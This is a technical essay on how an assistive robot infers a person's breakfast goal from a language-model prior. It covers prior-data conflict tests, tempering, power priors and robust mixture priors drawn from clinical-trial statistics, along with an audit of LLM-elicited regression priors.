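Some systems revise the list of possible goals as they go. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied people who had to guess which word someone was spelling with blocks, without a list of possible answers. Their model proposes words that would complete the letters stacked so far, scores each word by how well it explains the whole sequence of moves, and keeps only a few. For example, if someone places "i" on top of "nk", the model may propose "pink". If they then put "t" on top of the "p", "pink" no longer makes sense, because the "t" is in the way of using the "p".

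The same method could propose risotto as soon as stock and rice are both on the counter. Risotto then needs a score for everything she has already done, and a prior probability. If the prior comes from the same language model and is as low as the 0.0001 that prior B gives soup, risotto will no longer be impossible, but it will still take many actions to overtake coffee.

A small list of possible goals can also make an early error persist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues included misleading sequences, in which the first few moves suggested one word but were preparation for another. Both the people and the model kept guessing wrong words like "atom" and "custom" after the moves had stopped supporting them. Exact calculation over every possible word should avoid this, but it takes far more computation.

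Removing a goal is risky because it sets the probability back to zero. An assistant that keeps only its three best guesses under prior A would drop soup before she did anything. As a safeguard, the earlier method of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues for short-sighted planners occasionally proposes goals that are close to being achieved, including ones it has discarded. With stock and chopped carrots on the counter, it could propose soup again.

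*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes GOOD, a system that uses a language model to manage a list of possible goals during a conversation. In the paper's shopping example, a user first asks for cake ingredients, then wants a vanilla cake for 12, then adds that it must contain no dairy. After each exchange, the model proposes new sets of goals and removes unlikely ones. In one version, it compares the remaining sets in pairs, and a program uses the wins and losses to estimate how likely each set is. GOOD handles changing goals well because the final list doesn't have to resemble the first. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the resulting probabilities are optimal.

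BALI, the method behind Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot, also uses what the person does. Each time the person acts, a language model updates its list of possible dishes and scores each one by how well it fits the person's actions and any stated preferences. In cooking tasks where the list of possible dishes was open-ended, BALI predicted goals more accurately than GOOD and made fewer mistakes.

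In both systems, however, a language model both proposes and removes goals. If it rates soup at breakfast as very unlikely, it may never list soup, or may drop it after one ambiguous action. BALI also keeps a one-sentence summary of the task so that the robot doesn't overreact to a single odd action. If that summary is "she is making coffee" and she isn't, it could help keep the wrong guess in place. A designer can guard against this by never letting the model remove a goal that explains the recent actions better than the leading one, however unlikely it seemed at the start.

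### Testing for a conflict

*Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) defines a prior-data conflict as data that support values to which the prior gives little or no probability. A standard way for statisticians to detect one is a prior-predictive check, which uses the prior and the likelihood to calculate the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed. A very small probability means the data would be surprising if the prior were right.

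For k soup-like actions in a row under prior A, the probability is

0.01 × 0.6ᵏ + 0.99 × 0.2ᵏ

No result could be more extreme than every action being soup-like, so this probability is also the p-value. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026), software for checking the priors used in clinical trials, also reports surprise in bits, calculated as −log₂(p). One bit is as surprising as a fair coin landing heads, and ten bits is as surprising as ten heads in a row.

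| Soup-like actions in a row | p-value, prior A | Bits | p-value, prior B | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.204 | 2.3 | 0.200 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 4.5 | 0.040 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 6.6 | 0.008 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 0.0011 | 9.8 | 0.0003 | 11.6 |

With the common threshold of 0.05, which is also the default in Penn's software, the check signals a conflict at the second soup-like action under either prior. That is three actions before prior A gives way and seven before prior B does. (If the assistant allows the 10% chance of carelessness, the p-value for two actions under prior A rises to 0.055, and the signal comes at the third.)

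*Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (Nott, Wang and colleagues, 2016) proposes measuring how far the data have moved the posterior from the prior, then calculating how often a move at least that large would happen if the prior were right. This check is useful when the prior is very confident, because even a small change of belief can then be surprising. Under prior B, five soup-like actions raise the probability of soup to only 0.024, but if prior B were right, a shift at least that large would happen on only about one morning in 3,000.

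A signal doesn't mean she probably wants soup. Out of 100,000 mornings on which prior A is accurate, about 4,320 begin with two soup-like actions, and the person wants soup on only 360 of those. Nott and colleagues stress that these p-values measure surprise and are not evidence for any particular explanation. Penn advises against using them as a strict accept-or-reject rule, because such checks usually lack the data to support that kind of rule. An assistant that repeats the check after every action will raise more false alarms than one that checks once.

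The check also doesn't show which of the four explanations is right, since each can produce surprising actions. The likelihood might be wrong too. For example, if someone has put the stock in front of the milk, every coffee drinker will take the stock out first. *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another* (2012) therefore tests the prior only after finding no evidence against the rest of the model.

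In the kitchen, the designer first tests whether any listed goal fits. Someone who wants soup has a 0.08 probability of taking five soup-like actions in a row. That is unremarkable, so the likelihood and the list could both be right, and it is reasonable to suspect the prior. If she instead takes 12 actions, four of each type, a person with any of the four goals would take so few useful actions only about 6% of the time. The designer then has some reason to suspect a problem with the list, the likelihood or her attention, although 12 actions are too few to be sure.

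Even a real conflict may not matter if enough evidence will follow. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) describes it as a mistake to proceed with a contradicted prior unless the data will certainly overwhelm it. If she is making a slow stew with 30 steps, her actions will probably correct even prior B soon enough for the assistant to be useful. If she is heating a tin of soup, the assistant may see only three or four actions, so it will have to change its prior or ask her.

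## Tempering the prior

An assistant that will see only three or four actions can't count on them to outweigh prior A. Tempering makes the prior easier to outweigh by raising its probabilities to a power α between 0 and 1 and rescaling them:

P_α(goal) = P(goal)^α ÷ the sum of P(goal)^α over all candidate goals

The rescaling divides every goal by the same total, so it cancels out when we compare two goals. The odds between them are the original odds raised to the power α, which in logarithms is

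ln(tempered odds) = α × ln(original odds)

The number of soup-like actions needed to cancel a prior is its log odds divided by the log of the likelihood ratio, so α multiplies that number too. With α = 0.5, prior A's odds fall from 90 to 1 to about 9.5 to 1. The number of actions needed drops from 4.1 to 2.05, so soup takes the lead at the third action instead of the fifth. Prior B's odds fall from 9,900 to 1 to about 99 to 1, and soup takes the lead at the fifth action instead of the ninth.

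| α | Coffee under prior A | Soup under prior A | Soup-like actions needed, prior A | Soup-like actions needed, prior B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

At α = 0, every listed probability becomes 1 before rescaling, so the result is the uniform prior.

A probability of zero stays at zero for any α above 0, so tempering doesn't help identify the goal of someone making risotto, or of someone making soup if the language model rounded its answer to "soup: 0%".

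An α above 1 sharpens the prior, and a negative α reverses its ranking of the goals. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes language models as doing something similar internally, raising a prior based on word frequency to a power that depends on the input.

### Power likelihoods and sampling temperature

A designer can easily confuse tempering the prior with raising the likelihood to a power, but the second has the opposite effect on the soup drinker. In this kitchen, raising the likelihood to the power 0.5 is the same as halving β, so she waits for nine soup-like actions under prior A instead of five.

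Weakening the likelihood makes sense when the likelihood itself is slightly wrong. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, suppose that a small fault has corrupted the data. Instead of assuming that the model produced exactly the observed data, they assume that it produced something close to them. The result is approximately a likelihood raised to a power, and the power shrinks as data accumulate, so that n observations count as only

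1 ÷ (1/n + 1/c)

observations, where c is a limit set by how much corruption the analyst expects. In their example, an experiment should succeed half the time, but corruption shifts the rate to 51%. With enough data, ordinary Bayesian inference rejects the correct rate of 50%. Miller and Dunson allow for an error of about two percentage points, which gives a limit of 1,250 observations, and their method keeps favouring 50% however much data arrives. It still rejects 50% when the data come from a rate of 56%.

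A limit like this would make a wrong goal prior harder to overturn. If c were ten actions, prior A would hold until the seventh soup-like action and prior B until the 52nd. If c were eight, prior B would never give way.

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each token, the word or word fragment it writes next. If the model writes its prior as text, such as "coffee: 0.90", a higher temperature makes that number vary more from one reply to the next but doesn't systematically flatten the prior.

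The two operations match when the designer reads the prior from the model's next-token probabilities, each goal's name is a single token, and the designer ignores all other tokens before rescaling. A temperature of 2 is then equivalent to α = 0.5. With longer names, the model applies the temperature to each token separately, so the result generally differs from tempering the probability of the whole name.

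*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) examines methods that multiply two sets of next-token probabilities, one from the model's prior and one that uses the context, each raised to its own power. Some of these methods give the prior a negative power, which pushes the model away from words that are likely under the prior. They could help an in-context assistant give more weight to what the person did, but they don't produce a tempered prior over breakfasts.

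### Discounting old trials

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they plan a small trial and already have data from a larger one on somewhat different patients. Ibrahim and Chen proposed the power prior for this in 2000. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by the prior the analyst held before the old trial. If that earlier prior was flat, the power prior is the tempered posterior from the old trial.

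*Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of prior to a lupus drug tested on 1,125 adults and 92 children. An exponent of 1 would give each adult as much weight as a child, 0 would ignore the adults, and 0.5 would count them as roughly 560 patients.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the best exponent when the aim is to predict the new data:

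α* = d ÷ (2ND + d)

Here N is the size of the old sample, and d is the number of quantities to estimate. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the old data's distribution differs from the new data's. When D is zero, the best exponent is 1. Otherwise the old data are never worth more than d ÷ 2D new observations, however large N is.

Suppose a language model simulates 10,000 breakfasts that match prior A, while real people want each of the four goals as often as in the earlier sample of 200 breakfasts. With four goals, d is 3, and D is about 0.075. The best exponent is 0.002, so the 10,000 simulated breakfasts count as much as 20 real ones. Once the designer adds the 200 real breakfasts, the estimate for coffee is 0.76, whereas it would have stayed at 0.90 if the simulated breakfasts had kept their full weight.

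This exponent discounts evidence about how common each goal is, rather than flattening a guess about one person. Without any real records, the discounted simulations still give coffee a probability of 0.84. The discount would help the person making soup only after the designer had recorded other people's breakfasts.

### Choosing α

The simplest choice is to fix α in advance. For power priors, a rough value is often good enough. Reznik calculates that doubling the best exponent adds only about 0.15 to the total log-loss for each quantity estimated. *ANPP* (2024) mentions a way to get a guide value from how much results vary between studies.

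But a designer with no data on real people can be wrong by far more than a factor of two. Raising a bell-shaped prior to the power α multiplies its width by 1 ÷ √α, so the 16-fold widening that Arcanjo and colleagues needed requires an α of about 0.004. An α of 0.5 would have widened that prior by only 41%.

The designer can instead fit α so that the assistant's confidence matches its hit rate across users. This means trying different values on a sample of real people and keeping the one with the lowest log-loss. The 200 recorded breakfasts give these results:

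| | Prior A | Prior B |
|---|---|---|
| Best α | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Log-loss before tempering | 0.90 | 1.47 |
| Log-loss after tempering | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability of coffee after tempering (75% wanted it) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Probability of soup after tempering (4% wanted it) | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Soup-like actions needed after tempering | 3 | 3 |

The two priors end up almost the same because both rank the goals correctly and their main fault is overconfidence. Real priors will rarely fit this pattern so neatly. A sample of 200 people determines prior A's α to within about 0.1, and a sample of 20 to within about 0.3. The designer should also measure the improvement on people whose data weren't used to fit α.

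The fitted α can be above 1, which sharpens the prior. Renda and colleagues found that models were underconfident about jobs, and a goal prior that was similarly underconfident would need this sharpening.

### Why one person's actions settle little

An assistant can learn only a limited amount about α from the person it is helping. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.5 on each of α = 1 and α = 0.5. After three soup-like actions, the probability that α is 0.5 rises to 0.69, but it can never exceed 0.87, however many soup-like actions follow. If the person instead keeps filling the coffee machine, the probability that α is 1 never exceeds 0.58.

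This is because α describes how well the prior matches people's goals, and a morning reveals only one goal. More actions make that goal clearer but don't add a second one. Learning α this way gives exactly the same posterior over breakfasts as averaging the two tempered priors before she acts. Coffee would start at 0.78 and soup at 0.04, and soup would become the most likely breakfast at the third soup-like action.

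The same thing happens with clinical trials. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, examined two trials of an antibiotic, with risk ratios of 1.16 and 1.17. They started with every exponent from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the trials' near-perfect agreement hardly changed that distribution. Even with unlimited patients and exact agreement, the average exponent would rise only from 0.5 to about 0.6. They suggest this is because the unit of information is the data set rather than the patient, and there are only two data sets.

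Disagreement has a stronger effect. Shen and colleagues prove that if the old and new results differ at all, the estimated exponent goes to zero as both data sets grow. They don't regard it as a flaw that the exponent fails to reach 1 when the results agree, since one can hardly show from two data sets that they are interchangeable. Reznik agrees that the exponent should fall to zero when the results disagree, but calculates that its failure to reach 1 when they agree reduces accuracy.

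Another method, called empirical Bayes, picks the single exponent that makes the new data most probable. In the kitchen example, this exponent would swing between extremes, with α = 0 after one soup-like action and α = 1 after one coffee-like action.

Over many mornings, the assistant could learn α properly, but by then her own record would be a better guide. If she makes soup ten mornings in a row, the best α is close to 0, which gives soup a probability of only about 0.25, while her record would justify a much higher one.

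### Optimal discounting against a robust mixture

If the exponent is uncertain, the analyst has to decide which values are plausible before seeing the new data. Shen and colleagues looked for the best way to do this. In their method, the analyst states the largest difference between old and new results that they would tolerate, then uses a distribution for the exponent that balances the case where the results agree against the case where they differ by that amount.

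They simulated 30 old and 30 new measurements with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the squared error, averaged over the two cases.

| Largest tolerated difference | Optimal distribution | All exponents equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.069 |
| 1.5 | 0.052 | 0.059 |

The improvement is 5% to 12%. Shen and colleagues also compared their method with a robust mixture, which gives equal weight to a prior based on the old data and a vague prior. When the old and new means differed by 0.5, optimal discounting had the lower error. At differences of 1 and 1.5, a different version of discounting, which is almost a mixture itself because it concentrates the exponent near 0 and near 1, did better than the robust mixture.

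*Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Extrapolation of Treatment Effects* (Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods in simulations based on six pairs of real trials. The table shows the median squared error relative to ignoring the old trial, so numbers below 1 mean the old data helped.

| Method | Same effect in both trials | New effect half as large | No effect in the new trial |
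|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues' discounting | 0.23 | 0.60 | 1.56 |
| Fixed exponent | 0.20 | 0.66 | 1.78 |
| Robust mixture | 0.27 | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| Old data at full weight | 0.08 | 0.72 | 2.66 |

Discounting did better than the mixture when the old trial was right or half right, and worse when the old trial was badly wrong. The model's guess about the person who wants soup is also badly wrong, which is an argument for mixing. But these medians partly reflect how heavily each method relied on the old data. Fauvel and colleagues therefore also compared methods with similar false-positive rates, for the case where the new effect was half as large as the old one. A fixed exponent then had a typical error 1% above the best available, compared with 6% for Shen and colleagues' discounting and 31% for the mixture.

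For most methods, using the old data helped only if the effects in the old data and the new trial differed by less than about 1.5 standard errors of the new estimate. Fauvel and colleagues note that the new trial alone can hardly detect a difference that small. These errors all concern the size of a treatment effect, so the exact figures don't apply to breakfasts.

### What tempering costs

A single exponent flattens the probabilities that rest on known facts along with those that are guesses. Suppose prior B gives toast a probability of 0.002 because the language model's input includes the fact that the toaster is broken. With α = 0.5, the probability of toast rises to 0.04, even though the broken toaster is a good reason to rule it out.

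Tempering also delays help for people with typical goals. If the assistant acts only above a probability of 0.8, prior A lets it start the coffee before the person does anything. With α = 0.5, the probability of coffee starts at 0.65, so the assistant waits until the person has filled the machine. If prior A was accurate, tempering also makes the assistant switch to soup too early. Over 100,000 mornings, it would switch after three soup-like actions in a row on 720 mornings when the person wanted coffee and only 216 when the person wanted soup.

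An extreme prior stays extreme after tempering. If the prior gives soup a probability of one in a million and coffee 0.99, α = 0.5 still leaves coffee ahead by about 1,000 to 1. Soup then needs seven soup-like actions to overtake coffee, instead of 13.

Long lists of goals cause the opposite problem. Suppose the prior assigns coffee a probability of 0.99, porridge 0.009, and each of a thousand odd dishes one in a million. Tempering with α = 0.5 raises the odd dishes' combined probability from 0.001 to 0.48, slightly more than coffee's. A designer who tempers a prior over every combination of twenty ingredients would mostly add probability to meals nobody eats.

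### Signs of a wrong α in the logs

If α is too low, the assistant's leading guess changes often, especially in the first few actions and with typical people. Under prior A, a single visit to the cupboard puts porridge ahead of coffee whenever α is below 0.43, and one in five coffee drinkers goes there first. At α = 0, 40% of coffee drinkers take a first action that puts another goal ahead of coffee.

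If α is too high, the assistant keeps its first guess long after the person has contradicted it. A designer can measure this delay on mornings when the first guess was wrong, by counting the actions between the first prior-data conflict signal and the point where the assistant changes its guess. Without tempering, the delay is three soup-like actions under prior A and seven under prior B.

A long delay can also come from a β that is too low or from too much allowance for carelessness. Tempering changes only where the count starts, so if the guess keeps switching late in the morning, the designer should suspect a β that is too high or a person who really is changing her mind.

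A programming error can also cause late switching. The program should apply the exponent to the prior once, before the first action. If it instead applies α = 0.5 to the posterior after every action, it also discounts the person's behaviour. However long she works on the soup, the odds of soup against coffee never exceed 9 to 1, and one coffee-like action then brings the odds back to about even.

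Because the updating happens in a separate calculation, the designer can rerun it on the logged actions with other values of α and count the switches and delays separately for typical and unusual users. The results are only approximate because some of those actions were responses to the assistant's help. For example, someone might have touched the coffee machine while moving an unwanted mug that the assistant had put on the counter.

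## Mixing in a uniform or behavior-only prior

Tempering shrinks the delay in proportion, so an extreme guess stays extreme. Mixing sets a limit on the delay instead. It averages the language model's prior with a second one:

P_mix(goal) = (1 − ε) × P_LM(goal) + ε × Q(goal)

Here P_LM is the language model's prior, Q is the second prior, and ε is the second prior's weight. If Q is uniform over K listed goals, it adds ε/K to the prior probability of each, so ε/K is the minimum for any listed goal. With four goals and ε = 0.2, the minimum is 0.05, even for a listed goal that the language model gave zero probability, though a goal missing from the list still has zero probability.

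| Goal | Prior A | Prior A, mixed | Prior B | Prior B, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.842 |
| Porridge | 0.07 | 0.106 | 0.0079 | 0.056 |
| Toast | 0.02 | 0.066 | 0.002 | 0.052 |
| Soup | 0.01 | 0.058 | 0.0001 | 0.050 |

The odds of coffee against soup are now about 13 to 1 under prior A and 17 to 1 under prior B. Three soup-like actions overcome odds of up to 27 to 1, so soup becomes more likely than coffee at the third action under both priors, instead of at the fifth under A and the ninth under B.

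### How the cap works

However confident the language model is, the mixed odds against a listed goal can't exceed

1 + K × (1 − ε) ÷ ε

| ε | Highest possible odds against soup | Most soup-like actions needed | Prior A | Prior B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 397 to 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 77 to 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 37 to 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 17 to 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5 to 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

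A rough choice of ε is usually good enough, because dividing it by ten adds only about two actions before the person's actual goal becomes the most probable. If the language model assigns soup a probability of one in a million, soup becomes the most probable goal at the third action with mixing at ε = 0.2, but at the seventh with tempering at α = 0.5.

Mixing can also worsen predictions for coffee drinkers less than tempering does. It multiplies prior B's probability for soup by 500 while lowering coffee's by only 0.15. To put soup ahead at the third action under prior B, tempering has to lower coffee's starting probability to about 0.76, while mixing can leave it at about 0.89.

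Tempering, however, fits the 200 recorded breakfasts slightly better. With the best ε, about 0.2 for prior A and 0.32 for prior B, mixing gives log-losses of 0.81 and 0.83, compared with 0.80 for both after tempering. Both priors rank the four goals correctly, but the uniform part of the mixture gives every goal the same probability.

The cap also makes it harder to explain away actions that contradict a wrong guess. When the assistant allowed a 10% chance that the person was careless all morning, prior B held until the eighteenth soup-like action, but after mixing at ε = 0.2 it holds only until the fourth. When the assistant allowed a 1% chance that someone who wanted another breakfast was also preparing soup for lunch, prior B never gave way, but after mixing it gives way at the third soup-like action.

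### How the evidence moves the weights

The starting weights of 0.8 and 0.2 change as the person acts. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior's weight by the probability of the actions so far under that prior, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. For three soup-like actions, the probability is 0.0080 under prior B and 0.06 under the uniform prior. The products are 0.0064 and 0.012, so prior B's weight falls from 0.80 to 0.35.

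| Soup-like actions | Weight of prior B | Probability of coffee | Probability of soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.93 |

If the assistant helps only with a goal whose probability is above 0.8, it now stops making coffee after one action that suggests soup and starts on the soup after four. Without mixing, prior B delayed those changes until the eighth and tenth actions. If the person instead fills the coffee machine three times, prior B's weight rises to 0.93.

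The program doesn't have to calculate these weights. Averaging the two priors once, before the first action, and then updating as usual gives the same probabilities for the goals. The weights are still worth logging because they show how far the assistant has moved from the language model's guess.

A designer who is unsure about ε might give it a probability distribution. *WAIC-Optimized Weight Gating for Mixture Priors in External Data Borrowing* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proves that the estimate then depends only on the distribution's average. If every ε from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the assistant behaves as it would at ε = 0.5. To learn a better ε, the designer needs data from many people, such as the 200 breakfasts.

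### Where the method comes from

Medical statisticians use this kind of mixture, as well as power priors, to discount the results of earlier trials. Schmidli and colleagues proposed the best-known version, the robust meta-analytic-predictive prior, in 2014. The analyst combines the earlier trials to predict the result in a new one, allowing for differences between trials, and then mixes that prediction with a vague prior. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019) interprets the vague prior's weight as the probability that the earlier trials are irrelevant to the new one.

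Their example is a trial of secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, a form of arthritis that affects the spine. In eight earlier trials, 127 of 513 patients in the control groups had improved. The prior for the new control group's improvement rate had an average of 26%, but it carried only as much weight as data from 43 patients, partly because results had varied across the earlier trials. That was still enough for the researchers to give a placebo to only six people, one of whom improved.

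One in six is close to what the historical prior predicted. Suppose the analysts had mixed in a flat prior, under which every rate of improvement is equally likely, with a weight of 0.2. The single improvement would have raised the historical prior's weight from 0.80 to 0.90. If five of the six had improved, the historical prior's weight would have fallen to 0.18, and the estimated rate would have been 67%. With the historical prior alone, the estimate would have been 33%, because a prior of that form always gives an estimate between its own prediction and the observed rate.

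*Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) describes the two parts similarly, as the belief that the outside information is consistent with the new data and the belief that it is completely unrelated. In the kitchen, ε = 0.2 taken literally would mean that the language model's guess is irrelevant to one person in five, and that those people are equally likely to want any of the breakfasts.

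People often choose the weight for its consequences. Penn uses 0.20 in an example to limit the influence of any one prior. *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (Zhang, Zhang and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes a study in China of a drug already tested elsewhere. The planners had scientific reasons to give the global results a large weight, but they had to hold it to 0.3 to keep the false-positive rate at 20%. Zhang and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since a weight of 0.3 implies that the drug probably works differently in China. A kitchen designer who picks ε to get a three-action cap is also choosing a weight for its consequences, and shouldn't treat the resulting 0.05 as an estimate of how many people want soup.

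### Letting a conflict test set the weight

Some methods choose the weight after looking at the new data. *From priors to performance* (2026) describes one of them, the self-adapting mixture, which sets the weight from a likelihood ratio. The ratio depends on the smallest difference that would matter clinically, which trial planners specify. *Adaptively Combining Randomized and External Control Data Using a Mixture Prior* (2026) takes a similar approach to survival data, with a separate weight for each time interval and some smoothing between neighbouring intervals. Another method bases the weight on the prior-predictive p-value, the same measure of surprise that indicated a conflict at the second soup-like action.

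Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2017), in *Mixture Data-Dependent Priors*, set the weight by measuring the distance between the data and the informative prior. They acknowledge the standard objection that such methods use the data twice, once to choose the prior and again to update it. They respond that the method approximates a fuller model in which the weight is also unknown.

In the kitchen example, using the data twice can do harm. Suppose the assistant replaces prior A with the uniform prior as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05. Two soup-like actions trigger the switch, and the assistant then counts them again as evidence, which raises the probability of soup from 0.25 to 0.75. Over 100,000 mornings on which prior A is accurate, it would start soup for 360 people who wanted it and 3,600 who wanted coffee. The ordinary mixture counts each action once and still rates coffee as more likely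 than soup after both.

A weight that adapts to the data can also adapt too little. In Zhou and colleagues' example, 46.6% of treated patients and 43.5% of controls respond, a difference that isn't statistically significant (p = 0.105). The response rate for historical controls is 40%. Two adaptive methods and one fixed-weight method all use enough of the historical data to lower the estimated control rate and make the treatment look significantly better. Zhou and colleagues propose first checking whether the historical data would improve predictions of the new controls, and ignoring it if not.

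With that check, borrowing is all or nothing, which has risks. Fauvel and colleagues found that test-then-pool methods, which use a test to decide whether to combine old data with new, often performed poorly.

### Choosing the second prior

A uniform prior needs only a list of goals, not data, but it works badly when the list is long. With 100 goals and ε = 0.2, the cap rises from three actions to six. With 1,000 goals it is eight, and with the roughly one million combinations of 20 ingredients it is 14.

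Lindley's paradox is an extreme form of this problem. If the vague prior covers an enormous range, it gives almost no probability to any particular result, so the informative prior keeps its weight however badly it fits the data. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a hypothetical trial with an almost infinitely wide vague prior, where the historical prior keeps practically all the weight no matter how much the trial data disagree with it.

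Ratta and colleagues show that a very wide prior can work if it is given more weight. In the kitchen, though, keeping a three-action cap with 100 goals would require an ε of about 0.8, which would lower coffee's starting probability to about 0.21 under prior B. Spreading the second prior evenly over kinds of breakfast works better. With ten kinds, the assistant would need at most four actions to work out that someone was making some sort of soup, provided those actions all favoured soups by three to one. It could then narrow down which soup.

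Like tempering, mixing in a uniform prior raises the probability of toast when the toaster is broken, from 0.002 to 0.05 under prior B at ε = 0.2. The designer can prevent this by giving impossible goals zero probability in the second prior.

A behavior-only prior needs records of what other people wanted. The counts from the earlier sample of 40 people, with one added to each goal, give coffee 0.70, porridge 0.16, and toast and soup 0.07 each. Mixing this prior into prior B at ε = 0.2 puts soup ahead at the fourth action, one action later than with the uniform prior, because soup is uncommon. But there is no reason to keep the behavior-only prior's weight as low as 0.2. On the 200 breakfasts, its best weight when mixed with prior A is about three quarters.

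The floor for each goal is now ε times the goal's probability in the second prior. Adding one to each count keeps that floor above zero.

A behavior-only prior also assumes that the new person resembles the people in the sample. Weber and colleagues call this exchangeability and advise checking that earlier patients are comparable with the new ones before using their results. Forty breakfasts recorded in one office may be a poor guide to what people eat at home, and breakfasts recorded at seven in the morning will mislead an assistant at noon. The language model can at least take a change of place or time into account. If the records come from several households that differ widely, the designer should count them as fewer people, much as the arthritis trial counted 513 patients as 43.

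The person's own history can come in gradually as it builds up. One way is to treat the language model's prior as if it were c earlier breakfasts:

P(goal) = (c × P_LM(goal) + number of mornings she had that goal) ÷ (c + n)

After n mornings, this is the same as mixing in her past frequencies with weight ε = n ÷ (c + n), which starts at zero and grows. If c is 10 and she has made soup on all ten mornings so far, then under prior A soup has a probability of 0.505 and coffee 0.45, so soup leads before she touches anything.

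Her history can also become outdated. Suppose she makes soup on 60 winter mornings and switches to porridge in spring. Porridge now has a probability of 0.01 and soup 0.86, so she has to go to the cupboard five times before porridge overtakes soup. Soup also took five visits under prior A. Adding a uniform prior with a weight of 0.1 reduces the number for porridge to three, and dropping old mornings from the count would also help.

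The history should record what she actually wanted. If the assistant logs its best guess each morning instead, it will record coffee on days when she was making soup, and these mistakes will strengthen the prior that caused them.

### An audit of language-model priors

The most thorough test of whether mixing protects against a bad language-model prior comes from statistics rather than goal inference. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, a November 2026 audit by Ran Zou and Yang Liu, studied linear and logistic regression with small samples, where an analyst predicts an outcome such as a house's price from a few features. Zou and Liu asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to estimate how strongly each feature affects the outcome and to say how uncertain each estimate was. They used the answers as a prior and compared the resulting predictions with those from standard priors, which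 assume no effect until the data show one.

They also checked whether the models were using knowledge or just remembering well-known datasets. When they hid the features' names, the models guessed zero or close to it, so the useful information came from the names. They then collected 1,434 New York home sales from May and June 2026, too recent for either model to have seen. With 20 sales to learn from, Gemini's prior reduced the typical prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best standard prior, but this advantage had disappeared by 100 sales.

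The results on the other datasets were weaker. With 20 data points, Claude's prior reduced the error by 3.2% on a partly simulated set of Californian house prices and by 0.8% on a diabetes dataset. On the real Californian prices, its error was 25% higher than that of the best standard prior. A few extreme houses caused the higher error, and Claude's prior did best on the rest.

Zou and Liu also give a formula for how long a wrong prior can still be useful. In a simple case where the features are unrelated to each other, the prior gives a more accurate estimate than the data alone up to a sample size of

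n* = σ² ÷ (δ² − 2τ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, δ is the distance between the prior's mean and the true value, and τ is the prior's standard deviation. If δ² is no more than 2τ², the prior helps at every sample size.

The formula applies roughly to estimating the share of people who want coffee. Suppose the language model guesses 90% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the true share is 75%. Then σ² is 0.75 × 0.25, δ is 0.15 and τ is 0.05, so n* is about 11. The guess improves the estimate for the first 10 or so recorded breakfasts and makes it worse after that. If the model had given a standard deviation of 11 points or more, its guess would have improved the estimate however many breakfasts were recorded. The designer can't calculate n* in advance, because δ depends on the true share. The formula also doesn't apply to the number of actions one person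 takes, because those actions reveal a single goal rather than an average.

For an external test, Zou and Liu wrote down the rules for choosing datasets before they retrieved any, and ended up with 18 problems. Gemini supplied the priors. With 20 data points, its prior beat the best standard one by 1.7% to 7.4% on six problems. On eight, it ranged from 1.2% better to 3.7% worse. On the other four, the error rose by 9% to 57%. Two of those four used synthetic data whose descriptions didn't match how the data had been generated.

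Zou and Liu then tested two safeguards. The first was a hard gate, which uses the language model's prior in full if the model's guess is closer to a rough estimate from the data than that estimate is to zero, and otherwise ignores the prior. The second was a mixture of a prior centred on the model's guess and a standard prior, with weights that change with the evidence as they do in the kitchen. The table compares each safeguard with the best of three fixed policies (always using the prior, never using it, and always mixing).

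| Safeguard | Largest loss on any external problem |
|---|---|
| Hard gate | 13.9% |
| Evidence-weighted mixture | 7.5% |

The gate made errors in both directions. On an air-quality dataset, it accepted a harmful prior every time, for a loss of 12.5%. Its worst loss came on a problem where the prior was useful but the gate almost always rejected it. The mixture also had its worst loss on that problem, where it used the prior too little.

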